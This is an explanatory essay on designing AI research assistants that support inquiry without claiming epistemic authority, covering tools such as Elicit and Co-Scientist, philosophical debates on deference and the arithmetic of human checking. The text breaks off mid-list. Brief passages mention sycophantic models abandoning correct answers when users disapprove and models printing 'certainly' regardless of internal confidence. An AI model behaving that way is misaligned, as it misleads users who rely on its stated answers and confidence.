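# Designing AI Research Assistants That Support Inquiry Without Claiming Epistemic Authority

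## What AI research assistants do and what it means to claim epistemic authority

An AI research assistant is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own) that helps a person investigate a question by searching, summarising, proposing hypotheses or running analyses. It claims epistemic authority when it presents an output in a way that encourages the user to accept it on the assistant's word instead of for reasons the user can examine. A designer who wants to avoid this has the assistant do much of the investigation but leaves the user to evaluate, revise and take responsibility for the conclusions. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a perspective article from the University of Toronto, calls this kind of assistant a Knowledge-Building Partner. The article starts from the complaint that people often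 treat a model's fluent output as authoritative knowledge. A possible drawback of the design is that users who overrule an assistant more reliable than they are will tend to make more mistakes.

### Kinds of assistant

Literature tools find papers, sort them and extract their data. Elicit sells one for systematic reviews, which collect all the evidence on a question using a protocol fixed in advance. According to Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews*, the software suggests criteria for including papers, which the user can accept, edit or add to. It then screens up to 40,000 papers. The user gets a reason and supporting quotations for each exclusion, extracted data with every entry linked to its source passage or figure, and a report covering up to 200 papers.

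Other assistants are agents that write long reports with citations. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, using tools such as web search. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a current example. The model drafts a research plan, which the user can change before the run starts. During the run, the user can interrupt to narrow the focus or change the sources. The user then receives a structured report with citations, a list of the sources and a history of the research.

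Co-Scientist, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in May 2026, uses several agents to generate hypotheses. One drafts hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a third compares them in pairs and ranks them by Elo rating, the scoring method used in chess. The system then refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses and repeats the comparison. The scientist receives a research proposal to review, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that users are responsible for any decision they make with the system. According to Kohli and Matias in *Gemini for Science*, individual researchers get access through a tool that attaches clickable citations to the claims.

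Some agents also run experiments. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which works on machine learning, where an experiment is usually a computer program. The system produces an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses and plots the results, and writes a manuscript.

These products differ considerably in how many of their decisions users can see. An Elicit user can open any exclusion and disagree with it. The AI Scientist has already chosen the methods and comparisons in its manuscripts, and a reader may have to check the code to find those choices.

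### Stages of inquiry

An investigation can be divided into six stages. The examples in the table concern whether a class of diabetes drugs lowers the risk of dementia, a question discussed again at the end of the section.

| Stage | What happens | In the dementia question |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Someone chooses a question and decides what would count as an answer | Which patients, and compared with which other treatment? |
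| Generating ideas | Candidate answers and explanations appear | The drugs protect the brain, or doctors give them to healthier people |
| Gathering evidence | Someone finds existing studies or runs new ones | Searching for trials and patient records |
| Evaluating | Someone judges how far the evidence supports each candidate | Asking whether the groups were comparable |
| Revising | The question, hypothesis or method changes in response | Restricting the question to people over 70 |
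| Committing | Someone stands behind a conclusion | Publishing it, or advising a patient |

Real investigations loop back through these stages many times, and software now does much more than gather evidence. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a laboratory in which agents studied quantum spins in diamond. The first experiment agreed with the agents' theoretical predictions. Repeated reference measurements then showed that the signal had drifted during data collection, so the system classed the result as inconclusive and changed the measurement protocol without loosening its criteria for success. The revised experiment met those criteria. One investigation cannot show how often agents will be this careful, but it makes it hard to argue that evaluation and revision should be left to the user merely because machines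 are incapable of them. Committing to a claim raises a separate, normative issue, because whoever commits to it has to defend it and withdraw it if it fails.

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a distinction that applies across the stages. The context of discovery covers how someone came to think of an idea, and the context of justification covers the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, and the daydream was not evidence for or against it. Similarly, an assistant can arrive at a hypothesis by a process nobody can follow without harming the inquiry, as long as nobody accepts the hypothesis until there is evidence that people can inspect.

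*AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a case at Imperial College London that shows the difference between producing a hypothesis and having reason to believe it. Researchers there were studying how bacteria of different species exchange DNA. They gave Co-Scientist only public literature and data and withheld their own unpublished results. About two days later, the system produced an explanation that largely matched what the team had concluded from years of experiments. The reason to believe the explanation came from those experiments.

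In practice, assisting with research and judging its claims overlap. A tool that ranks hypotheses is already evaluating them, and a tool that chooses which papers to retrieve shapes the evidence. It is also often hard to check how current systems justify their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems, most of them in machine learning. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds (which fix the program's random choices) or execution traces (records of its steps) needed to reproduce a run. The paper points out that a polished manuscript can rest on a weak comparison or on one good result selected from many attempts.

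### What an epistemic authority is

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than you to get something right, so you have reason to accept its word. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) quotes and builds on a more exact definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Jäger defines authority relative to a person, a domain, a time and an epistemic goal, such as forming true beliefs. A source is an authority for a person if the person correctly believes that the source can and will help them reach that goal in that domain. The source must also be able to help because it is in a "substantially advanced epistemic position" compared with the person in that domain at that time.

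Each variable narrows the claim. A cardiologist is an authority for her patient but perhaps not for another cardiologist. An authority need only surpass the person asking, whereas an expert has to surpass most people in the community. The cardiologist's authority on hearts doesn't extend to tax law, and she can lose it by falling behind the research. The goal matters too, because a source that reliably supplies true answers may be little help to someone who wants to understand why they are true. S also has to recognise the advantage, so on this definition even a brilliant source is not an authority if nobody believes it.

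Whether software can qualify as an epistemic authority depends on how much "can and will help" requires. Belief-based accounts require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Functionalist accounts require only that it be in a superior position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange defends the functionalist view, arguing that some AI systems already serve so clearly as authorities that belief-based accounts must be wrong. A defender of those accounts could reply that a thermometer measures fever better than a hand on the forehead, and that we rely on it without calling it an authority. There is also a dispute over whether an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons or be added to them.

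For a designer, it is more useful to keep apart being reliable, being treated as an authority and claiming authority.

Reliability is a track record on a particular task. Elicit reports that its software keeps 97% of relevant papers and rejects 93% of irrelevant ones when screening abstracts. When screening full texts, it keeps 99.5% of relevant papers but rejects only 70% of irrelevant ones. The product's reliability therefore depends on the step and on which error matters to the user.

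Being treated as an authority is a fact about users. People may accept whatever a weak system produces, or ignore a strong one.

Software claims authority through the way it presents its output, and it can do so without any intention. A highly reliable search tool can return the relevant passages without claiming authority, while a chatbot can claim authority on a subject where it is usually wrong. A chatbot can also claim authority that it has, so showing that an output claims authority does not show that the output is wrong or that the user should reject it. In formal mathematics, the user hardly needs to rely on trust, because a proof checker verifies every step of a model's proof. Ding and colleagues consider this the purest case of a claim that others can audit.

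### How an output claims authority without saying so

An AI research assistant claims epistemic authority when it gives a single answer to a question that has several defensible ones, even if it never tells the reader to trust it. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026), 15 researchers thought aloud as they explored literature with Elicit, Research Rabbit (a paper-discovery tool) and an AI tool of their choice. Seven complained that the tools wrote in the same assertive manner whether or not a clear answer existed. One had given up on AI tools because "No matter what question you ask, the platform always gives you an answer". Eleven of the participants were doctoral students, and the study recorded their impressions without measuring the tools' accuracy. Still, when prose sounds equally sure throughout, readers can't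 tell from it which claims need closer checking.

Lange also says that AI systems in general show no hesitation or self-doubt that could alert a user to a problem. This is truer of image classifiers than of language models, which can easily write "I am not certain." But that phrase is informative only if the model uses it more often when the evidence is weak.

Citations can add to the impression of authority without adding support. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the literature tool OpenScholar, warns that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources. Invented sources are easy to catch, but one of Gautam and Choi's participants described real citations that had no connection to the point at hand, and a user has to read the paper to catch those. *Kosmos* (2025) presents a data analysis agent whose reports link every claim to the analysis or source it came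 from. However, an average run involves 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code, so a user can check any given claim but hardly all of them.

Omissions in an output are harder to notice than errors. A scientist at Stanford gave Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows, and the system at first overlooked a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After she corrected the system, 张 reports, it found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells. She could correct it because she knew her data, whereas someone who did not know the data would have had no reason to doubt an analysis that looked complete.

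A tool's layout matters as well as its wording. *The Design Space of Recent AI-assisted Research Tools* (Ye, Varona and colleagues, 2025) closely examined thirteen tools and found that most gave users little opportunity to turn suggestions off. SenseMate, which suggests themes in qualitative data such as interviews, hides its suggestions until the user asks for them, so the user can form a view first. It then shows the reasoning behind them.

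### Overtrust, overreliance and underreliance

Overtrust means trusting an assistant more than its reliability on the task warrants. Because overtrust is an attitude, researchers usually study the behaviour it produces, which is called overreliance. They can measure overreliance as acceptance of wrong outputs. Underreliance, the opposite error, means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs.

Anyone evaluating an assistant needs to measure both overreliance and underreliance. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance is 75% and her underreliance is 5%. Ben accepts 60 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so his overreliance is 20% and his underreliance is 25%. Suppose also that both find the correct answer whenever they reject a wrong one, and end up wrong whenever they reject a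 right one. Anna finishes with 81 correct answers and Ben with 76, while the assistant alone would have scored 80. Ben accepts far fewer wrong answers than Anna but still makes more mistakes, because the assistant is usually right. If the assistant got only half its answers right, the same rates of overreliance and underreliance would put Ben ahead.

### One question, two replies

Imagine a user who asks whether GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, lower the risk of dementia. The studies in the two replies below are imaginary, and both replies use the same ones. Here is a reply that claims authority:

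> GLP-1 receptor agonists lower the risk of dementia. In five observational studies of 400,000 people with type 2 diabetes, patients who took the drugs were diagnosed with dementia 30% less often than patients on other diabetes drugs, although they tended to be younger and wealthier. A two-year randomised trial of 2,000 people confirmed the pattern, with 21 cases in the treated group and 24 in the comparison group.

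And here is one that does not:

> In five observational studies of 400,000 people with type 2 diabetes, patients who took GLP-1 receptor agonists received a dementia diagnosis 30% less often than patients on other diabetes drugs. The patients on GLP-1 drugs also tended to be younger and wealthier, so the gap could come from the drugs or from differences between the patients. A randomised trial avoids that problem because it assigns the drug at random. The one trial I found followed 2,000 people for two years. There were 21 cases in the treated group and 24 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A longer trial would help tell the two explanations apart.

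Both replies contain the same numbers. The first opens by stating which answer is right and organizes the rest around that verdict. It mentions the most important weakness in the evidence only in a clause beginning with "although", where it reads as a detail. The word "confirmed" is a worse problem, because the trial found a difference of 3 cases, and with so few cases, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(21 + 24), or 6.7, between two equal groups. A user could work this out from the figures, but the reply gives them no reason to try.

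Hedging only the first sentence, to say that the drugs "may lower" the risk, would make the reader less sure of the conclusion but no better able to judge it. The second reply gives the reader a rival explanation and identifies the kind of study that could distinguish between the two. It could also give a verdict without claiming authority, for instance that the drugs' benefit remains unproven because the only trial was too small and too short, since a reader who thought the trial adequate would know exactly where to disagree.

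## Whether the assistant should ask to be believed

Even when an assistant gives reasons for its verdict, it remains an open question whether the user should accept the verdict simply because the assistant is good at questions of that kind. Philosophers disagree about this even for human experts. Some think a layperson should adopt the expert's view and set her own reasoning aside, while others think she should weigh the expert's view together with everything else she knows. There is also a dispute over whether a language model's output is the sort of thing that deserves belief at all.

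### The argument for withholding authority

In *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, Woodruff and Hewitt base their case for the Knowledge-Building Partner on the claim that model outputs are not knowledge. They argue that these outputs lack the reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment that knowledge requires. They conclude that people and software should divide the work, with people keeping reflective control.

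The argument draws on several theories. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described inquiry as the passage from doubt to settled belief. Wilfrid Sellars held that when we call someone's state knowledge, we place it in the "space of reasons", where a person can justify what she says. The psychologist Keith Stanovich divides the mind into an autonomous part that reacts automatically, an algorithmic part that works through problems, and a reflective part that sets goals and decides when to think again. Woodruff and Hewitt credit language models with strong autonomous and algorithmic abilities, including recognizing patterns and developing hypotheses, but regard reflective control as distinctly human.

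That last claim is hard to maintain for every system of 2026. Arai's agents for quantum experiments, for instance, downgraded their own result to inconclusive. Even if the agents were only following a procedure that people had designed, they were regulating their work, as a student does when she repeats a reference measurement because her supervisor taught her to. But Ding and colleagues' warning about manuscripts built on one good result out of many applies to systems that regulate themselves badly. It seems better to assume that reflective regulation varies between systems and tasks, and to test for it.

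Resistance to revision is a less obvious requirement, since good inquirers do revise their claims. The plausible version is that a claim should survive mere disagreement but give way to a good reason. A sycophantic model fails this requirement by abandoning a right answer as soon as the user expresses disapproval. A model can also answer the same question differently on two runs, which leaves it with no stable claim to revise. But Arai's agents revised their protocol while keeping their criteria for success, and Kosmos improved its analysis after a scientist corrected it. These two cases don't establish a general ability, but they make it doubtful that outputs lack this kind of resistance merely because a model produced them.

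Normative commitment is the strongest of the three premises. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes participants in a practice of giving reasons from the tools they use. When a model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", it makes no commitment that it is prepared to defend or can be held to. Alice, who runs the model and interprets the sentence, bears any responsibility for the claim. The paper also considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. On this account, the ratings are not reasons that the model accepts or disputes, even though they look a little like criticism.

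Whether software could ever have commitments depends on what a commitment requires. The *Categorical Analysis* holds that it requires conscious agency and mental states. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* instead argues that a capacity for "meta-reflection" is both necessary and sufficient. It describes that capacity in terms of resource rationality, the study of how an agent with limited time and computing power should think, and presents it as a target for engineers. On that view, a system that follows a norm without being committed to it merely conforms and deserves no praise, but a different system might have commitments. The premise that software lacks commitments would then be true of most present software, but not of software in general.

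Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs more support. A printed tide table has no knowledge and cannot defend its predictions, yet a sailor who overrules it by looking at the water is likely to run aground. So the fact that an output is not knowledge doesn't settle who should evaluate it. That also depends on who evaluates better and who must answer for the result. These may not be the same, because a person can be accountable for a conclusion she reached by relying on something more accurate than herself.

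### The argument for replacing your own reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by judging for themselves. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. In Lange's summary of this track-record argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you do best to adopt its view, because adding your own evidence risks lowering your accuracy. The source's view is then a preemptive reason, one that replaces your own reasons on the matter.

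Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your errors are independent of the authority's. You will disagree on 34% of the questions, with the authority right on 27% and you right on 7%. If you always follow the authority, you will score 90%. If you follow your own view in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements, you will score 85%. Following your own view in some disagreements can raise your score above 90% only if you have some way of telling which ones you are right about.

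Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrow form of the view, adapted from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. It concerns a layperson who has good reason to think that someone else is an expert in a domain. When she finds out how confident the expert is in a claim, she gains a reason to adopt the same confidence, and her own evidence from that domain is "screened off", meaning that it would be irrational for her to use it. There is one exception. Evidence that she has reason to think the expert ignored keeps its weight. In terms of probability, if *E* is the layperson's evidence for a claim *p* and *c* is the expert's confidence in it, screening off means that

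P(*p* | *c* and *E*) = P(*p* | *c*).

Once you know what the expert concluded from *E*, in other words, *E* has nothing to add.

The argument for this is a reductio. Suppose a cardiologist who has considered a patient's family history is 90% confident that a symptom is harmless. If the patient then gives that history more weight, her own confidence will differ from 90%. But she has reason to believe that the cardiologist collects and weighs such evidence better than she does, so she would be adopting a figure she has reason to think is less accurate than the cardiologist's.

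Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, replies that a layperson could give her own evidence some weight and still reach the expert's figure if she gives the expert enough weight. Hexsel answers that evidence which never changes her confidence has no weight. Lackey also proposes that people follow the expert except when they are sure the expert is wrong. But as Grundmann pointed out, laypeople are often sure of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann also blames part of the public distrust of experts on the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking.

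Hexsel's definition covers only persons, so extending it to an AI research assistant takes an additional argument. It also covers only authorities for laypeople, whereas many users of research assistants are specialists. A geneticist who disagrees with an assistant about genetics, for example, falls outside it. Hexsel also excludes philosophy, because most philosophers probably don't have a substantial number of true beliefs in their fields, and the same worry would apply to any young or unsettled area of research.

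What a source tells you can also differ from what it concludes. Lackey describes a doctor who abuses patients while assuring them that the procedure is standard. She argues that preemption would oblige the patients to believe him. Hexsel replies that it obliges them to follow only what an authority really believes, and the doctor is lying. A similar gap can arise in software without any intent to deceive. A model trained to sound assured may print "certainly" whether its internal estimate is high or middling, so a defender of preemption has to show that the printed confidence tracks anything before asking a user to adopt it.

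### Lange's objections and his rule

Lange grants that the track-record argument is especially appealing when applied to AI. Some narrow systems don't tire, avoid certain human biases and improve faster than a person can. He also says they are free from social and economic pressures, which is less convincing because the companies that sell them face many such pressures. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is a machine.

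One of Lange's objections to preemption, in which an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons, is that authorities are fallible and may miss something the layperson knows. Lange says a system with an impressive record looks infallible, and its users may assume it has already considered their reasons. Another objection is that deference can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they no longer question. Software can shape what its users see, so they may never see the information that would make them doubt it. This applies to a literature tool, since a user who checks its summary against the papers it retrieved relies on the tool for both. Lange's remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up their grounds for a belief without receiving new ones. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis ends up with a conclusion she can't reconstruct.

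The last of these fits an image classifier better than a current assistant, which can print pages of reasoning. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that chain-of-thought, the text in which a model sets out intermediate steps, leads people to regard the model as humanlike and epistemically superior, and so to defer to it. If so, users may defer to an assistant merely because it shows its reasons, without examining them.

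Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, which treats an artificial authority's output as a contributory reason that users weigh together with their own reasons. He turns this into a rule that users defer unless any of four conditions holds, in which case they withhold or reconsider deference. The table applies the conditions to the earlier question about diabetes drugs and dementia, with invented examples.

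| Lange's condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | The assistant has a good record at finding trials, and the user asks it to judge what caused a difference |
| Reliability undermining | There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors | It has twice described an observational study as a trial |
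| Conflicting authority | A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | An epidemiologist reads the same studies and reaches another conclusion |
| Novel evidence | The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | The user knows that one hospital in the data recorded dementia wrongly |

Each condition is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the justification for trusting the output. Lange distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence against the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence for it. The epidemiologist's disagreement is a rebutting defeater, while the pattern of mislabelled studies is an undercutting one. The mislabelling would be a reason for caution even if nobody disputed the conclusion.

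A defender of preemption can reasonably ask how Lange's view differs from preemption. Hexsel already lets the layperson use evidence that the authority ignored, which is nearly the same as Lange's condition about novel evidence. Hexsel's version also gives no one a reason to follow a source outside its domain. And although Lange defines AI outputs as contributory reasons, his rule requires users to defer whenever none of the four conditions holds. For most questions, a user would do the same thing under either view.

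Hexsel and Lange still differ over evidence that the assistant has already weighed. Suppose it read all five dementia studies and judged the difference between the patients to be minor, while the user thinks it important. On Hexsel's view, a layperson should drop her opinion, while Lange's definition would allow it to count. Lange can add that someone who keeps using her own reasons is more likely to notice a defeater. The preemptionist answers that people may keep evidence in mind without letting it affect their confidence. That is logically possible, but few people working to a deadline are likely to have the discipline to do it.

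The agreement between the two views is more useful for design than their dispute. A user can apply either view only if she can find out where the system has proved reliable, what kinds of mistakes it makes and which evidence it considered. If the system only gives her a conclusion to believe, she has none of this information, so even a committed preemptionist has grounds to object. Lange himself concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. He would require at least sustained accuracy in the domain, ongoing checks of that accuracy, and a way for users to detect defeaters. Medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

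### Whether software can be an authority

Both views assume that an assistant can be an epistemic authority. Belief-based accounts of authority rule this out if language models have no beliefs. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) recounts that Rico Hauswald considers this objection in a 2025 article on artificial epistemic authorities, but is struck by how closely users' dealings with these models resemble novices' dealings with experts. Hauswald sees three possible responses: denying that the models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition of authority.

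Hauswald redefines deference so that it doesn't require the model to have beliefs or intentions. On his account, a user defers to a model by treating its outputs as indicators of the truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition of authority is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so the tree would be an authority on its own age. Bell thinks this reduces authority to reliability. Hauswald could add a requirement that the source respond to questions, which would exclude trees but might still include pocket calculators. Bell would rather leave the definition alone and ask what we would do if the model were a human witness. To choose between two experts in an unfamiliar field,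 we look at their track records, their possible biases and whether other experts agree with them. All of these have counterparts in software, so a user can compare two assistants this way without deciding whether either has a mind.

Mizrahi argues that language models should not be treated as authorities because they are "bullshit machines" and because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. The term goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This first objection seems weaker where reliability can be measured, since a process without concern for truth can still be accurate. The second is about who answers for a claim, so it would remain even if the model never made a mistake.

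*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, because expertise requires a relation to understanding and intellectual abilities that the systems don't have. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the paper allows AI at most a weak authority in certain contexts. But Ferrario and his colleagues argue that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, a hybrid agent emerges that can be both an expert and an authority, and that others should trust or distrust this hybrid.

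This moves the question from the model alone to the user and model together. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) reaches a similar position by a different argument, holding that a model's accuracy alone does not determine whether using it improves the production of knowledge. A user and model together may do better than either would alone, but this is not guaranteed, and simple arithmetic shows how they can do worse.

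### When checking lowers accuracy

Suppose an assistant is right with probability *a*. Its user checks every output, catching and fixing a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturning a share *f* of the right answers. The accuracy of the final answers is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The first term covers the right answers that the user keeps after checking, and the second covers the errors that the user corrects. The earlier example fits the formula, with *c* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05 for Anna and *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25 for Ben.

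A user might fix half of all errors and overturn only one right answer in twenty, so that *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. These values are hypothetical.

| Assistant's accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 40 | 0.860 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 47.5 | 0.9275 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 49 | 0.941 |

When the assistant is right 90% of the time, checking its answers is barely worthwhile. When it is right 98% of the time, a user who checks just as carefully raises the error rate from 2% to 5.9%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

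Checking raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, that is, when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *f*). For this user the limit is about 0.909, but it would rise to about 0.980 if she overturned only one right answer in a hundred. When an assistant is highly accurate, then, a designer may improve accuracy more by helping users recognise right answers than by making them more suspicious.

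The formula is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that human review can only help. It also leaves out a good deal.

First, it treats all answers alike. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and contain only 4 of the assistant's 20 errors, while the other 100 are hard and contain 16. If the user checks only the hard ones, with the same *c* and *f*, she fixes 8 errors and spoils about 4 right answers. Accuracy then rises from 0.98 to almost 0.984, whereas checking everything would have reduced it to 0.941. This works only if something identifies the hard questions in advance.

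The values of *c* and *f* vary with what the user can see and what she knows, and the assistant affects both. Her errors may also be correlated with the assistant's. If a flawed review article misled the assistant and she checks its answer against the same article, she will miss the error. With *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, lowering *c* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the final accuracy from 0.905 to 0.865, which is below the 0.90 she would get without checking. A second assistant may also be a poor checker if it learned from the same material.

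In research, moreover, people rarely know *a*. A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, may be a poor guide to the assistant's accuracy on an open question in another field. Suppose our user thinks that the assistant's accuracy is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95. Her checks would add about 3 percentage points at the low end and subtract about 2 at the high end. To narrow the range, someone has to check a sample of answers against a dependable standard. By a common statistical rule of thumb, even 100 checked answers without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%. The track-record argument therefore still requires some checking, because a track record consists of checked answers.

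The formula also allows only right and wrong answers, but a researcher can suspend judgment, and "the trial was too small to tell" is often the best conclusion. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so catching one dangerous dose could justify spoiling 49 trivial answers.

Finally, accuracy may not be the user's only goal. Someone who wants to understand why a drug appears to protect the brain will not learn why by accepting a correct statement that it does. She may also need to defend the conclusion to other people, or keep the skill to work without the assistant. *Beyond Epistemia* gives some idea of what understanding requires. It asks that users be able to compare claims with evidence, request alternative interpretations, and say why they accept, reject or suspend judgment on an output, without having to control every operation manually. Users could still defer to the assistant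 on routine matters, where the arithmetic most strongly supports doing so.

### People with AI against AI alone

In Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system was much more accurate than unaided physicians. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report from the Korean outlet iNews24. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

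The comparison has limits. 박 notes that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

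More importantly, these results compare physicians with the system and don't show how well physicians do when they use it. They give a value for *a* but none for *c* or *f*. At an accuracy of 83%, checking would help only if a physician corrected the system's errors at almost five times the rate at which she overturned its right answers. A physician who solves 36% of such cases might still manage that, since noticing that a proposed diagnosis contradicts a blood test is easier than finding the diagnosis from scratch. But if she chose her own diagnosis whenever the two differed, her accuracy would still be 36%.

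Older experiments did measure the combination. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Consistent with the formula, the combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. In one bird identification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The combination also did worse on decisions, such as classification, than on creating content, so the finding may not apply to every stage of research.

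Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, and the AI in them often just displayed a prediction. Later work with language models found the same gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

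People may do badly with a good assistant because they overrule its answers, but the conversation can also go wrong before it gives one. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 members of the British public on medical scenarios. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Users often left out information the model needed, so the accuracy of the answers depended partly on the user. They also did not always pick up a correct suggestion when the model gave one. Telling people to defer more would have addressed only part of the problem, and an assistant that asked about the missing symptoms might have helped more.

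All of these models are much weaker than current ones. Overruling a more accurate model is more often a mistake, so the disadvantage of the combination could grow. Assistants might also get better at asking questions and explaining their answers, which could reduce it. The Microsoft figures don't show which is more likely, because they include no physicians who worked with the system.

### Machine-checked proof

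In formal mathematics a user can accept a result without trusting the model or checking the proof herself. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, which is a programming language for mathematics. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and a short list of axioms. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

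How the model found the proof then doesn't matter, because the kernel applies the same test whether the model reasoned brilliantly or tried a million things at random. Reichenbach's distinction applies fully here, since the justification is complete without any account of the discovery. The check also avoids the trade-off in the formula. Apart from bugs and proofs too large to process, the kernel accepts every valid proof and rejects every invalid one, so its *f* is zero and using it can't make a good model worse.

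People still have to trust some things, but they can inspect them. The kernel could contain a bug, so it is kept small, and independent programs can recheck its work. A proof might also rest on an extra axiom or on Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, so a careful user has Lean list everything the proof depends on.

The larger risk is that the model has proved the wrong theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that one quantity, *x*, is never smaller than another, *y*, and the model states this as *x* − *y* ≥ 0 using natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true for any two natural numbers, and the kernel will accept a proof that is irrelevant to her problem. Someone has to read the definitions and confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. That is usually much less work than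 reading the proof, but it requires a person who understands the question. The mathematician must also decide whether the theorem was worth proving, which the kernel cannot check.

Few empirical claims allow a comparable check, though parts of them do. A program can rerun an analysis, recompute a figure or confirm that a quotation appears in its source. In the dementia example, software could check the trial's figures but could not establish from the observational studies alone whether the drugs had protected the patients.

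## Deciding which judgments stay with the user

The first step in designing an AI research assistant is to list the functions in a research task and assign each one to the assistant, the user or both. The functions should be fairly small. "Screening papers", for example, covers both writing the inclusion criteria and applying them to thousands of abstracts, and a user may want to hand over the reading but keep control of the criteria.

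Calling the assistant a "tool" or a "partner" doesn't determine who does what. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of the language in higher education research on generative AI, found that descriptions of AI as a tool contained the most statements about AI doing things. It concludes that AI described as a tool can do most of the intellectual work unnoticed, and that learners can stay in control of AI described as a partner.

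### Four questions about each function

The assignment depends on whether the choice involves values, how cheaply someone can check the result, how costly an error would be, and whether the user has the expertise to judge it. A designer can take these in order:

1. Does the choice depend on values? If so, the user makes it, and the assistant sets out the options and what would follow from each.
2. Can someone check the result cheaply? If so, the assistant does the work, and the user or a program checks it.
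3. If checking is expensive, would an error do much harm? If not, the assistant does the work and the user puts up with an occasional mistake.
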